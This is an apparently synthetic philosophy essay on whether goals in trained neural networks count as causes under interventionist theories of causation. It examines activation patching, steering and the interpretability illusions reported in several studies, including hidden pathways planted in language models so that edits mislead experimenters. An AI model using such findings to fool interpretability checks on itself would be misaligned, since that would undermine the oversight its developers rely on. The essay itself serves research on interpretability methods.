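# Interventionist Theories of Causation and Goals in Neural Networks

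## The question and the argument in outline

Interventionism holds that X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is roughly a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Interventionism is one of the manipulability theories, which treat a cause as a means of changing its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Collingwood, Gasking and von Wright among the earlier defenders of such theories. Peter Menzies and Huw Price offered an influential version in 1993. They defined causes by what a free agent could use to bring about an effect, and so had trouble with earthquakes, whose causes no agent can manipulate. The current form, associated mainly with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, does not require a human agent, so a natural process can be an intervention if it has the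 right causal history.

Engineers often describe trained neural networks by their goals, saying that one is trying to win at chess and another is trying to reach the exit of a maze. Such a goal might be a real cause of what the network does, or talk of goals might be a convenient summary of causes that lie in the network's arithmetic. The question matters in practice. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, and that people who work on safety need to know which they are dealing with. If the goal is also a cause, then changing it is a way to change what the system does.

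### What a trained network is

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers that encode a situation. For a maze, there might be one number per square, 1 for wall and 0 for floor. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total to get the unit's activation. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With this function, a unit that receives 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8 and −0.4, computes 0.8 − 0.2 and outputs 0.6. The activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output. In a maze-playing network, this could be one number for each possible move, and the network makes the move with the highest number.

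A network's weights usually start out random. A training procedure then runs the network repeatedly, adjusting the weights in whatever direction lowers the error or raises the reward. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. This difference affects where to look for a goal. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which in a network would be in the activations, from standing attitudes, which would be in the weights.

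Someone who has all the network's weights can therefore calculate every activation and the resulting move for any maze. The calculation requires no reference to a goal, and removing all talk of goals would not change any prediction. This is why one might doubt that the goal does anything.

Chalmers considers a close relative of this objection, that facts about the algorithm suffice in principle to predict and explain everything an AI system does. He replies that such an explanation may exist, but humans would struggle to follow it, and it would not tell them why the system acted and would miss generalisations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner accept that one could write out a large language model as a single giant function, but say the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The largest version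 of Llama 2, for example, has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They call it a "re-description fallacy" to try to settle questions about a model's causal organisation by re-describing its work as matrix multiplication.

All of this seems right, but someone can accept it and still doubt that goals are causes. People need the idea of goals to make sense of a network, which is a fact about people. The idea's usefulness is not by itself a reason to count goals among the causes of what the network does.

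### Goals without minds

Describing something by its goals does not require crediting it with a mind. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly treats an AI system as an agent to the extent that its actions adjust as they would be expected to if it had beliefs and goals, and leaves open whether it really has any.

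This way of talking draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires recommend. In an example from Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Jim announces that he is going to get a cup of coffee, and Jane predicts, without using any physics, that he will walk to the kitchen. Eronen also reports the standard complaint against Dennett, that his account appears to turn beliefs and desires into abstract objects with no power to influence behaviour. Predicting behaviour well from a goal does not show that the goal makes a difference to it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats the success of goal-based explanation as evidence that a system really is an agent, whereas Dennett made it the definition of one. But List keeps causal control as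 a separate condition that a system must meet.

### A maze with two targets

The issue is easier to examine in a small imaginary network that plays mazes containing two targets, A and B. On each run the network heads for one of them, and the variable G represents which one. A *variable* is a feature of a system that can take different values, which for G are A and B. G is also a goal variable, because its value is the outcome the network is steering towards. The network has two hidden units (units in a layer between input and output) with activations h1 and h2. G is A when h1 + h2 is at least 1, and B otherwise. The network's next move depends on G and on the layout of the maze.

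| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | G | Move when A lies left, B right | Move when A lies right, B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | A | left | right |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A | left | right |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | B | right | left |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | B | right | left |

G is an agent-level variable, which means it is stated in terms of goals, beliefs and plans, with no mention of units or weights. Each pair of activations in the table is a *realiser* of a value of G, meaning a low-level state that makes G take that value. The pair 0.9 and 0.3 realises A, and so does the very different pair 0.2 and 0.8.

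G also *supervenes* on h1 and h2, meaning that it cannot differ unless at least one of them differs. The activations can still change without changing G. If h1 falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while h2 stays at 0.3, the sum is still above 1 and G is still A. Supervenience is not itself a causal relation. G's being A consists in the two activations adding up to at least 1, and is not a later effect of their doing so. Eronen describes the same arrangement for minds and brains, where a psychological variable supervenes on a large set of physical ones. Some combinations of physical values give it the value 1 and others the value 0. In a real network the set could include thousands of units, and we shouldn't expect the rule to be as simple as a sum.

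Suppose A lies to the left, h1 is 0.3, h2 is 0.4, and the network is about to turn right, towards B. If an experimenter overwrites h2 with 0.8, the sum becomes 1.1, G becomes A, and the network turns left.

### The argument

The case for calling G a cause of that turn has four steps.

1. A variable is a cause of an outcome if suitable interventions on it change the outcome in a stable way.
2. Some trained networks have a goal variable that such interventions can change.
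3. When the goal variable changes in this way, the network's behaviour changes accordingly.
4. So in those networks the goal is a cause of the behaviour.

"Accordingly" in step 3 means that changing G from B to A should make the network travel competently to A. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, because scrambling half the activations would also change the network's behaviour, probably by making it bump into walls.

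List uses two conditionals to reach a related conclusion. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without that state, and would have acted in the same way with it in other, similar circumstances. In the example, G meets both conditions, because the network would not have turned left with G at B, and with G at A it would have turned left even if h1 and h2 had been slightly higher. List also asks whether a system's goal states sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level microstates do, but the four steps don't depend on this because they require only that the goal is *a* cause.

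### The precedent in psychology

Psychologists routinely explain behaviour by mental states, usually without knowing which neural states realise them. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has argued that interventionism makes good sense of this practice, and he explains the idea in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16. The main example is a gas in a sealed container. Changing the temperature is a way of changing the pressure, so temperature is causally relevant to pressure, and we can say so without describing a mechanism. By contrast, a flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height, because moving the lamp that casts the shadow changes the shadow's length but not the height of the pole.

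Rescorla's example from psychology is motion perception. On one well-supported model, the visual system assigns a high prior probability (one held before the evidence) to the hypothesis that objects move slowly, which accounts for several motion illusions. When experimenters manipulate that prior, stimuli look faster. The model doesn't describe the neurons involved, but Rescorla thinks it gives a causal explanation because it specifies what to change and what will happen as a result.

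Beliefs can be treated the same way. Eronen cites the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's misinformation experiments. For example, people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, are later falsely told that the hat was red, and then report a red hat when asked about the event. By changing a belief, the experimenters have changed what people say. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, had also extended interventionism to psychology, and raised the problem of what makes a causal relation properly psychological and not merely biological. The same problem arises for networks.

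Mechanists object to this precedent. They hold that explaining something means describing the organised parts and activities that produce it, and a slow-speed prior is not obviously a part of anything. Siegel and Craver (2023) defend the mechanists, arguing that Rescorla and Woodward conflate separate problems about explanation, but they also warn against setting mechanistic and interventionist theories against each other. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for brains, because a network's whole mechanism can be inspected and because Millière and Buckner recommend interventions as a way to find mechanisms.

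Loftus could change a belief only through what the subject saw and heard, and she had to rely on random assignment and large groups to rule out other influences. An experimenter with a network can set a unit's value directly and rerun the same maze. But the experimenter cannot assume that a given network has a goal variable at all, whereas Loftus could assume that people have beliefs about hats.

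### Where the steps are open to attack

Some theories of causation conflict with the general thesis in step 1. On a causal-process theory, a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous physical process that transfers energy or some other conserved quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant. Interventionists say the failure caused the plant's death, because watering would have prevented it. Process theorists deny this, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. They could similarly deny that G caused the left turn, and look for its causes in the chip's electrical currents. Critics also call interventionism circular, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Interventionists admit that they have not reduced causation to anything else, but they answer that one can establish that a change to X was a proper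 intervention without first knowing whether X causes Y, which is why experiments can discover causes. In any case, the interventionist sense of "cause" is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know what would alter a network's behaviour.

Step 2 raises doubts about whether anyone can change the goal in the right way. Overwriting h2 changed G, but it necessarily changed h2 too. A critic can conclude that the experimenter only ever intervenes on units, and that the workings of those units leave no effects for the goal to cause (philosophers call this the exclusion problem). A more practical worry is that in a real network the units that fix the target may also help to represent the walls, so that no edit can change the target without also changing how the walls are represented. Some networks may also contain nothing like G, only many responses that happen to end at a target.

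In step 3, if "G is A" simply meant that the network goes to A, a change in G would change behaviour by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The example avoids this by defining G in terms of h1 and h2. It is also easy to mistake a variable that can be read from the network for one that affects its behaviour. Researchers often train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to read a feature off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond: good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a goal that a probe can read may have no effect on what the network does. And an effect that appears in one layout and vanishes in the next would not be the stable change that step 1 requires.

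Someone who accepts the first three steps can still object to the word "goal" in the conclusion, for a reason found in Rescorla's own work. *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012) defends the view that what a mental state is about can be causally relevant to what a computing system does. In the 3:16 interview, Rescorla gives the example of changing a person's desire for water into a desire for orange juice. The underlying representation must change too, so the person acts differently. But Rescorla restricts this view to systems that help to generate the meaning of their own states. On this view, the states of ordinary digital computers have only the meanings that observers assign to them. Observers can reassign those meanings at will without changing the computation, so the meanings are causally irrelevant.

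In the maze, renaming the targets so that a sum of at least 1 counts as "B" changes no activations, so the label causes nothing. The renaming also does not change the fact that a sum of at least 1 takes the network to one particular place in the maze, wherever the layout puts that place. Anyone who wants to redirect the network needs to know that fact, not the label. The four steps do not settle whether it amounts to meaning of the kind Rescorla requires. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* defends a more permissive position, on which content can be causally relevant even where the computation is insensitive to it.

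The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't require a system with a goal to have a mind. Eronen worries that interventionism might give thermostats beliefs that are real causes, and replies that we have no clear idea of what intervening on a thermostat's "belief" would be. That may be true of beliefs, but we can intervene on a thermostat's target temperature by turning its dial. Turning it up makes the heating come on, so the target temperature is a cause of what the heating does by the standard of step 1.

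## What counts as an intervention, and which edits to a network qualify

The early manipulability theories of Gasking, von Wright and later Menzies and Price centered on human action, and did not require a change to X to affect Y only through X. Menzies and Price hoped to explain causation without presupposing it, by defining causes in terms of what a free agent can bring about. They argued that everyone knows from an early age what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, so we can understand "bringing about" before we have a general idea of cause.

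Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show why a free act is not enough for an intervention. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so low readings and storms go together although the reading does not cause the storm. Menzies and Price expected this correlation to disappear when someone sets the dial by a free act. But an experimenter might check the pressure first and freely set the dial low whenever the pressure is low, and storms would still follow low readings. In the other example, an experimenter freely gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, and they recover more often because of the placebo effect. In both cases, it would be wrong to infer from the correlation that the reading causes storms or that the drug treats the illness.

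Pearl's account of intervention doesn't require an agent. He defines a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable's value depends on its direct causes. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after this change, which can differ from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when X is only observed to be x. For example, observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but setting the reading low doesn't, because the new equation for the reading no longer includes atmospheric pressure.

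A neural network already has this form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the input as coming from outside the model, the activations and the output as variables, and each layer's function as an equation. In the maze example, do(h2 = 0.8) means replacing the calculation of h2 with the value 0.8 and letting the rest of the network run. But do(G = A) is less definite, because many pairs of activations make G take the value A, and the notation does not specify which pair to use or what else may change along with it.

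### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's definition, which dates from 2003, places conditions on whatever does the changing. Call it I. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- **M1.** I is the only cause of X. It cuts X off from its previous causes, so that I alone fixes X's value.
- **M2.** I does not directly cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
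- **M4.** I leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y, if such a path exists.

The experimenter who checks the pressure violates M3, because the pressure causes both the dial setting and the storm. The placebo effect violates M2. A drug trial that also moved the treated patients to a better hospital would violate M2 and M4.

Interventionists answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that one can check these conditions without knowing whether X causes Y. To judge whether a drug trial is sound, one needs to know how the researchers assigned the patients and whether the two groups got the same care, but not whether the drug works. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the charge because it requires an intervention to leave all the other mechanisms undisturbed. If these include the mechanism linking X to Y, one would already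 need to know about that link.

Much of the causal knowledge that the conditions require is easy to get for a network. The code specifies which units feed which others, so an experimenter knows in advance that changing h2 cannot affect an earlier layer, and can list every later unit that takes it as input. Most of the difficulties below arise because the code does not show what information h2 carries besides its contribution to G.

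### Hard, soft and impossible interventions

An intervention that satisfies M1 is *hard*, since it completely removes the influence of X's old causes. A *soft* intervention adds a new, independent influence and leaves the old causes in place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an experiment gives people random amounts of extra income. Their total income still depends on their jobs, so M1 fails. But the experimenters can still learn the effects of income, because the extra money is unrelated to everything else about the people who receive it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* classifies setting a unit to zero as a hard intervention and replacing a group of units' calculation with a simpler one as a soft intervention.

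Interventionists also differ over whether an intervention must be possible. Pearl's operation sets the variable regardless of how this could happen. The Encyclopedia calls this a *setting* intervention and contrasts it with a *possibility-constrained* one. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also pull on the oceans directly and so violate M2. Woodward still counts the intervention as possible, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed. We have no comparable idea of what changing a kitten into a lizard would involve. On the stricter view, being a kitten therefore does not cause an animal to be warm-blooded, even though one could write an equation with species as a variable and set it to either value.

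An experimenter can write any numbers into a network's activations and the network will still compute a definite output, so interventions on units are always possible in Woodward's sense. Interventions on G need more care. In the maze example, the rule connecting activations to G is true by stipulation, but in a real network researchers infer such a rule from samples of normal runs, in which a unit's activation might range from 0 to 1. If they then set the activation to 50, the rule still yields a value of G, but they have no evidence that a state so far outside the sampled range represents any target.

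### Where one can act on a network

Millière and Buckner sort methods for studying a network's insides into probing, attribution (scoring the parts of an input by how much they matter to the output) and causal intervention. They argue that only causal intervention can reveal a network's causal structure. They add that a change in behaviour after an edit should fit the hypothesis under test and should not be explainable by mere disturbance of the network. Such edits also have practical uses, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include steering a model's behaviour and editing its knowledge among the applications to safety.

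An experimenter can act on a network in four places: its prompt (or other input), its activations, its weights, and its training. An edit can be a proper intervention on one variable but not on another, so the question here is whether each kind of edit is a proper intervention on G with respect to the network's next move.

#### The prompt

Suppose the maze input includes a coloured square indicating which target the network should head for. Changing the square's colour is a good intervention on the square but a poor one on G. M1 fails because the network still calculates G from the square and everything else in the maze. M2 may fail too, because the colour is available to the whole network, and some units might push the network left whenever the square is red, without involving G.

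A prompt can affect a language model's behaviour in many ways besides changing its goal. Telling a model to win a game by any means might change its goal, but it might also change the model's estimate of who is asking, or supply phrases that the model repeats. A model that does what its prompt asks could have a goal variable like G, or it could have many separate links from instructions to actions. Varying the prompt and watching the behaviour will not show which it has. An experimenter can still use prompts to produce runs with different values of G, and then copy activations from those runs.

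#### The activations

Editing activations gives much finer control. The table shows how four edits affect the two maze runs in which G is B.

| Edit | Run with h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.4 | Run with h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | sum 0.7, G is B | sum 0.7, G is B |
| Set h2 to 0 | sum 0.3, G is B | sum 0.6, G is B |
| Overwrite h2 with 0.8 | sum 1.1, G is A | sum 1.4, G is A |
| Copy in h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.8 from a run heading for A | sum 1.0, G is A | sum 1.0, G is A |
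| Add 0.1 to h1 and 0.3 to h2 | sum 1.1, G is A | sum 1.1, G is A |

The first edit is an ablation, which disables a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero. It is a hard intervention on the unit, but it can change G only in limited ways. If activations cannot be negative, removing one can only lower the sum, so ablation can turn A into B but never B into A. Ablation can also miss causes. Millière and Buckner report that experimenters can switch off many of a language model's attention heads (components that pass information between words) with little effect on its performance. One explanation is that other components do the same work. Geneticists face a similar problem with genes that become active only when another gene fails, so they disable the backup gene before they vary the main one. Experimenters can likewise disable backup units before they vary the main unit.

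Overwriting h2 with 0.8 is also a hard intervention on h2. It is not quite a hard intervention on G, because h1 also affects G and still depends on the maze. If h1 had been 0.1, the sum would have been 0.9 and G would have stayed at B.

Copying in both activations solves this. It is an interchange intervention, and it satisfies M1 because it replaces everything that fixes G. It satisfies M3 as long as the experimenter doesn't choose which runs to edit based on something that also affects the move, such as which way is open. Whether it satisfies M2 and M4 depends on what else the two activations do. If h1 also carries information about a wall, the edit will copy in that information from the other maze. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists patching correlated variables together in this way among the method's main risks.

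The last edit in the table adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the experimenter adds to the activations in every run. Experimenters often compute one by subtracting the average activations in one kind of run from the average in another. In the maze example, h1 and h2 both average 0.55 when G is A, and they average 0.45 and 0.25 when G is B, so the vector is 0.1 and 0.3. This is a soft intervention, like the extra income, because the maze still influences both activations. A run starting at 0.1 and 0.2 would reach a total of only 0.7 and stay at B. M1 therefore fails, but this does little harm because the same vector goes into every run, whatever the maze looks like. The worry about walls also applies here.

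The exclusion problem counts equally against every edit in the table, since nobody can change G without changing h1 or h2.

#### The weights

Whether an edit to the weights qualifies as an intervention depends on which weights it changes. An edit to the weights leading into h1 and h2 could fix h1 at 0.2 and h2 at 0.8 in every maze. This would be a permanent version of Pearl's replacement of an equation, and it could satisfy all four conditions. But an edit to the weights that carry h1 and h2 to later layers can change the network's moves while G stays the same, which violates M2. In a large network, it is often unclear whether a given weight comes before or after the goal variable.

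#### Further training

Training a network further is the least surgical of the four. It can change every weight at once, so it will normally fail M4. It also fails M1 because it doesn't set G to a value. The retrained network still calculates G from each maze, but by a different rule.

Training raises a further problem because it selects changes for their effect on behaviour. Suppose the network heads for B in some class of mazes, and a developer rewards it for reaching A there instead. Training might raise h1 and h2 in those mazes so that G becomes A. It might equally leave G at B and alter the later layers so that G = B sends the network to A in those mazes. Both solutions get the same reward. The developer has shown that the reward causally affects where the network goes, but not that it does so by changing G.

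### Activations that no real input produces

Overwriting h2 with 0.8 in the first run of the table gives the pair 0.3 and 0.8. Each number occurs in some normal run, but the two might never occur together. Woodward's treatment of the moon suggests that the edit can still count as a possible intervention. There may be no natural process that changes the moon's pull alone, but that doesn't matter as long as we can work out what would follow from such a change. Likewise, an edit isn't disqualified just because no input produces the resulting state. It does violate M2 if that state opens a route to the output that bypasses the variable under test.

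Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. They studied edits along a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations, because networks often seem to store information in combinations rather than in single units. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first unit holds x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but if it weren't, twice its value would be added to the output. The third also holds x, and the output gets its value from this unit alone.

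An experimenter now runs the network on 1 and on 5, and copies the second run's value into the first along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units go from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1. The output becomes twice 2 plus 1, or 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. The third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The edit used a difference in the first unit, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. The experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first two units carry the input to the output.

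Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that components in the seventh and eighth layers signal which of the two positions the repeated name occupied, and that later components use this signal to choose the other name. The eighth layer also contains a block of ordinary units that seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying values along it has the intended effect on the output. They searched both in this block and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its results. The table gives the effect of copying values from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. A 100 per cent reduction would eliminate the model's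 average preference for the right name.

| What the experimenters copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole idle block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the idle block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
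| The same direction, minus the part that the name-choosing components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect after this subtraction, but the direction in the idle block loses most of its effect, which suggests that the idle block's effect came from information the model was not using.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the subtraction test to the three-unit network and found that even the third unit, which does carry the input, fails it. After the subtraction, copying a 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 1.8. They also regarded 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own studies reached about 85 per cent, and they preferred to call such cases discoveries about how networks spread information across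 units. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job in GPT-2, so one component can matter even if it changes few answers on its own.

The reply does seem to show that the subtraction test is unreliable, but it has less force against the first row of the table. If the block really carried the position of the names, copying the whole block should have moved the answer at least somewhat the right way. One could answer that the block contains two signals that normally cancel out. Interventionism allows for this, since a cause can contribute to an outcome along each of two routes even when their effects cancel and changing it makes no difference overall. But Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which cannot contain anything the model learned.

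#### How common the problem is

Edits often produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that mixing activations from two runs will almost always do so eventually. For example, if the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r, combining the first unit's value at the disc's rightmost point with the second's value at its highest point gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box lined up with the axes avoids this.

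In tests on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three kinds of edit produced activations that lay further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations did. The first added average differences between activations, as a steering vector does, in 100 different contexts. The second replaced 2,000 activation vectors with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. The third consisted of 1,000 interchange interventions along trained directions.

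Much of this is harmless, because unnatural values don't affect the output if the later layers don't use them. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which a single steering vector works in two ways. The network sorts its inputs into classes A and B, and class B has two kinds of input. The vector is the average difference between the classes, and adding it makes the network classify both kinds as A. It does this through a unit that ordinary A inputs also use for one kind, and through a unit that stays at zero on every natural input for the other. By M2, adding the vector is therefore an intervention on the class for only one of the two kinds, and the output alone doesn't show which.

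An obvious remedy is to keep edits close to natural activations. On an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained their directions to produce natural-looking states, whereas the usual method trains them only to produce the right output. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Directions that had produced states further from natural activations also transferred less well to new cases. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a related technique, in which an edit follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie instead of cutting across it. Grant and colleagues warn, however, that hidden routes may remain even when the distances are small.

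Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, have since confirmed this warning. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did not affect the models' behavior on any test prompt, but certain edits could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off again to identify exactly which successful edits had depended on them, and did this for about 1.4 million edits.

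On a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the genuine one. Using a standard distance measure to pick the wrong-route edit from a pair would have given the right answer between 21 and 46 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen's alternative takes the units after the edit, forces each one back into the range it has in normal runs with the same output, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. This method was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

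Trained directions were especially prone to the problem. On the same task, when the planted pathways pushed units out of range, between 81 and 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 per cent for one task in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but only for a search that Liu and Chen had barred from using the genuine signal. The figures for unmodified models may be too low, because the check used can miss abnormal combinations.

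A control edit helps rule out some other explanations for an edit's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits to Gemma 3's activations at the text position where the model appears to hold its confidence in an answer, and at the next position. The edits moved the activations about equally far from their original values at both positions, but had very different effects on the confidence the model stated. General disturbance therefore can't explain the result, although a hidden route at the first position still could.

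#### Misleading edits within the natural range

An edit can also mislead without using anything dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that picks "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model may also have a direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women but plays no part in choosing the verb. If an experimenter combines this direction with the one that does control the verb, and copies values along the combination, the model appears to use "is" for a man and "are" for a woman. The direction that changes the verb is one the model uses all the time, whereas Makelov's example relied on a unit that is always zero on real inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that distributed alignment search produces such false features in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition when it allows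 slightly more flexible combinations than usual. Under M2, the edit is not an intervention on gender with respect to the verb, because it affects the verb through number.

A false goal variable could arise in the same way. One direction might distinguish runs in which the maze network heads for A from runs in which it heads for B, while an unrelated direction might push the network to the left. If A was always on the left in the experimenter's mazes, copying values along a combination of the two directions would appear to change the target. Testing a maze with A on the right would reveal the mistake, because the network would still turn left.

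## Whether a goal is distinct from the behaviour it is meant to cause

To test whether one variable causes another, an experimenter changes the first and observes the second, so the two must be distinct. Some definitions of a goal do not meet this requirement because they treat a goal as only a way of behaving.

### Independent fixability

Philosophers usually say that a cause and its effect must be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or logically implies it. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward thinks these criteria work poorly and proposes a test based on what interventions could do. A set of variables has *independent fixability* if interventions could set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others had. "Could" here means that logic, mathematics and the meanings of the terms allow it, so a combination can count as possible even if the laws of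 nature normally prevent it.

Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, illustrates the test with a wheel and one of its spokes. Turning the wheel changes the spoke's position, so by interventionism's basic rule alone, the wheel's position would be a cause of the spoke's. But nobody can turn the wheel without moving the spoke, unless they break the wheel. Neither position causes the other, because the two cannot be fixed independently.

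A spoke is part of a wheel, but that alone doesn't rule out a causal relation between them. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the channels that let ions through, which are themselves parts of the membrane. Experimenters can use a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels are doing. They can also alter the channels by molecular means while the clamp keeps the voltage steady. Woodward concludes that the voltage and the state of the channels are distinct enough for one to cause the other. By the same reasoning, a goal could be a feature of a whole network and still cause what one of its output units does.

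Woodward also discusses a cholesterol example from Spirtes and Scheines. Low-density cholesterol (LDL) builds up plaque in the arteries, high-density cholesterol (HDL) reduces it, and total cholesterol is, in the example, the sum of the two. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, for a total of 180. A researcher who puts all three variables in one model would test LDL by raising it while holding the other two fixed. But raising LDL to 150 with HDL at 50 makes the total 200, so the test is impossible. A careless researcher could conclude that LDL has no effect on the arteries. The remedy is to drop the total from the model.

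In the maze network, G is like total cholesterol in that its components fix its value by definition. With h1 at 0.3 and h2 at 0.8, no intervention could make G equal B. A causal model of the network should therefore contain either G or the two activations, but not all three. Woodward builds a reply to the exclusion problem on this point. G and the network's next move do pass the test, because an experimenter can set h2 to 0.8, so that G is A, and separately overwrite the output so that the network turns away from A. The weights make the move certain once G and the layout are in place, but the experimenter can still break that link by overwriting the output, which would be impossible if the link held by definition.

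### The objection from functionalism

G passes because its definition mentions only h1 and h2. Functionalists would define a goal differently, because they hold that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. In the standard example, pain is the state that tissue damage causes and that causes avoidance behaviour, such as pulling one's hand from a flame. On this definition, humans and octopuses can both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different.

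Philosophers traditionally say that the firing of nerve cells called C-fibres plays the pain role in humans. C-fibre firing is the *core realiser* of pain, the state that comes and goes as the pain does. It isn't sufficient for pain, since nobody would be in pain if C-fibres fired in a petri dish. The *total realiser* is sufficient, and consists of C-fibre firing together with the arrangement that lets tissue damage cause the firing and lets the firing cause avoidance.

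Rellihan argues that, under this definition, pain cannot cause avoidance. Independent fixability requires that interventions could make pain present and avoidance absent. C-fibre firing meets the corresponding requirement, because a surgeon could cut the connection between the C-fibres and the nerve cells that start the movement, and the C-fibres could then fire without any avoidance. But the cut would also destroy the arrangement that made the firing count as pain, so the pain would disappear too. Pain therefore cannot cause avoidance, which contradicts the functionalist definition of pain as a state that does. Rellihan leaves open whether to reject functionalism or interventionism.

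The argument resembles an old complaint about explaining opium's effect by its "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. Ned Block raised this complaint against functionalism in 1989, and thought functionalists could escape it with a theory of causation based on what would have happened otherwise. Rellihan replies that this escape fails if such a theory must include independent fixability.

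Functionalists could weaken their definition so that being in pain requires only circumstances in which avoidance would follow if nothing else changed. This allows pain without avoidance when something else does change. Rellihan objects that a creature might have C-fibres whose firing always disrupted those circumstances. It would satisfy the definition even though its "pain" never caused avoidance, and pain must sometimes cause avoidance. This objection seems weaker than the main argument, because a functionalist could also require that states of this kind sometimes cause avoidance in the creature. That requirement concerns what happens over many occasions, so it still allows pain without avoidance on any one of them.

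Woodward thinks ordinary desires pass the test. People can want a beer without drinking one, and can drink one out of politeness without wanting it, so the desire can cause the drinking. But if someone defined the desire so that anyone who drinks a beer must want it, Woodward would agree that the relation was not causal. Whether goals can cause behaviour therefore depends partly on how one defines goals.

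### Goals defined by prediction

Some definitions in AI research tie goals closely to behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It defines a system as goal-directed with respect to a utility function, which scores each outcome, to the extent that one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function.

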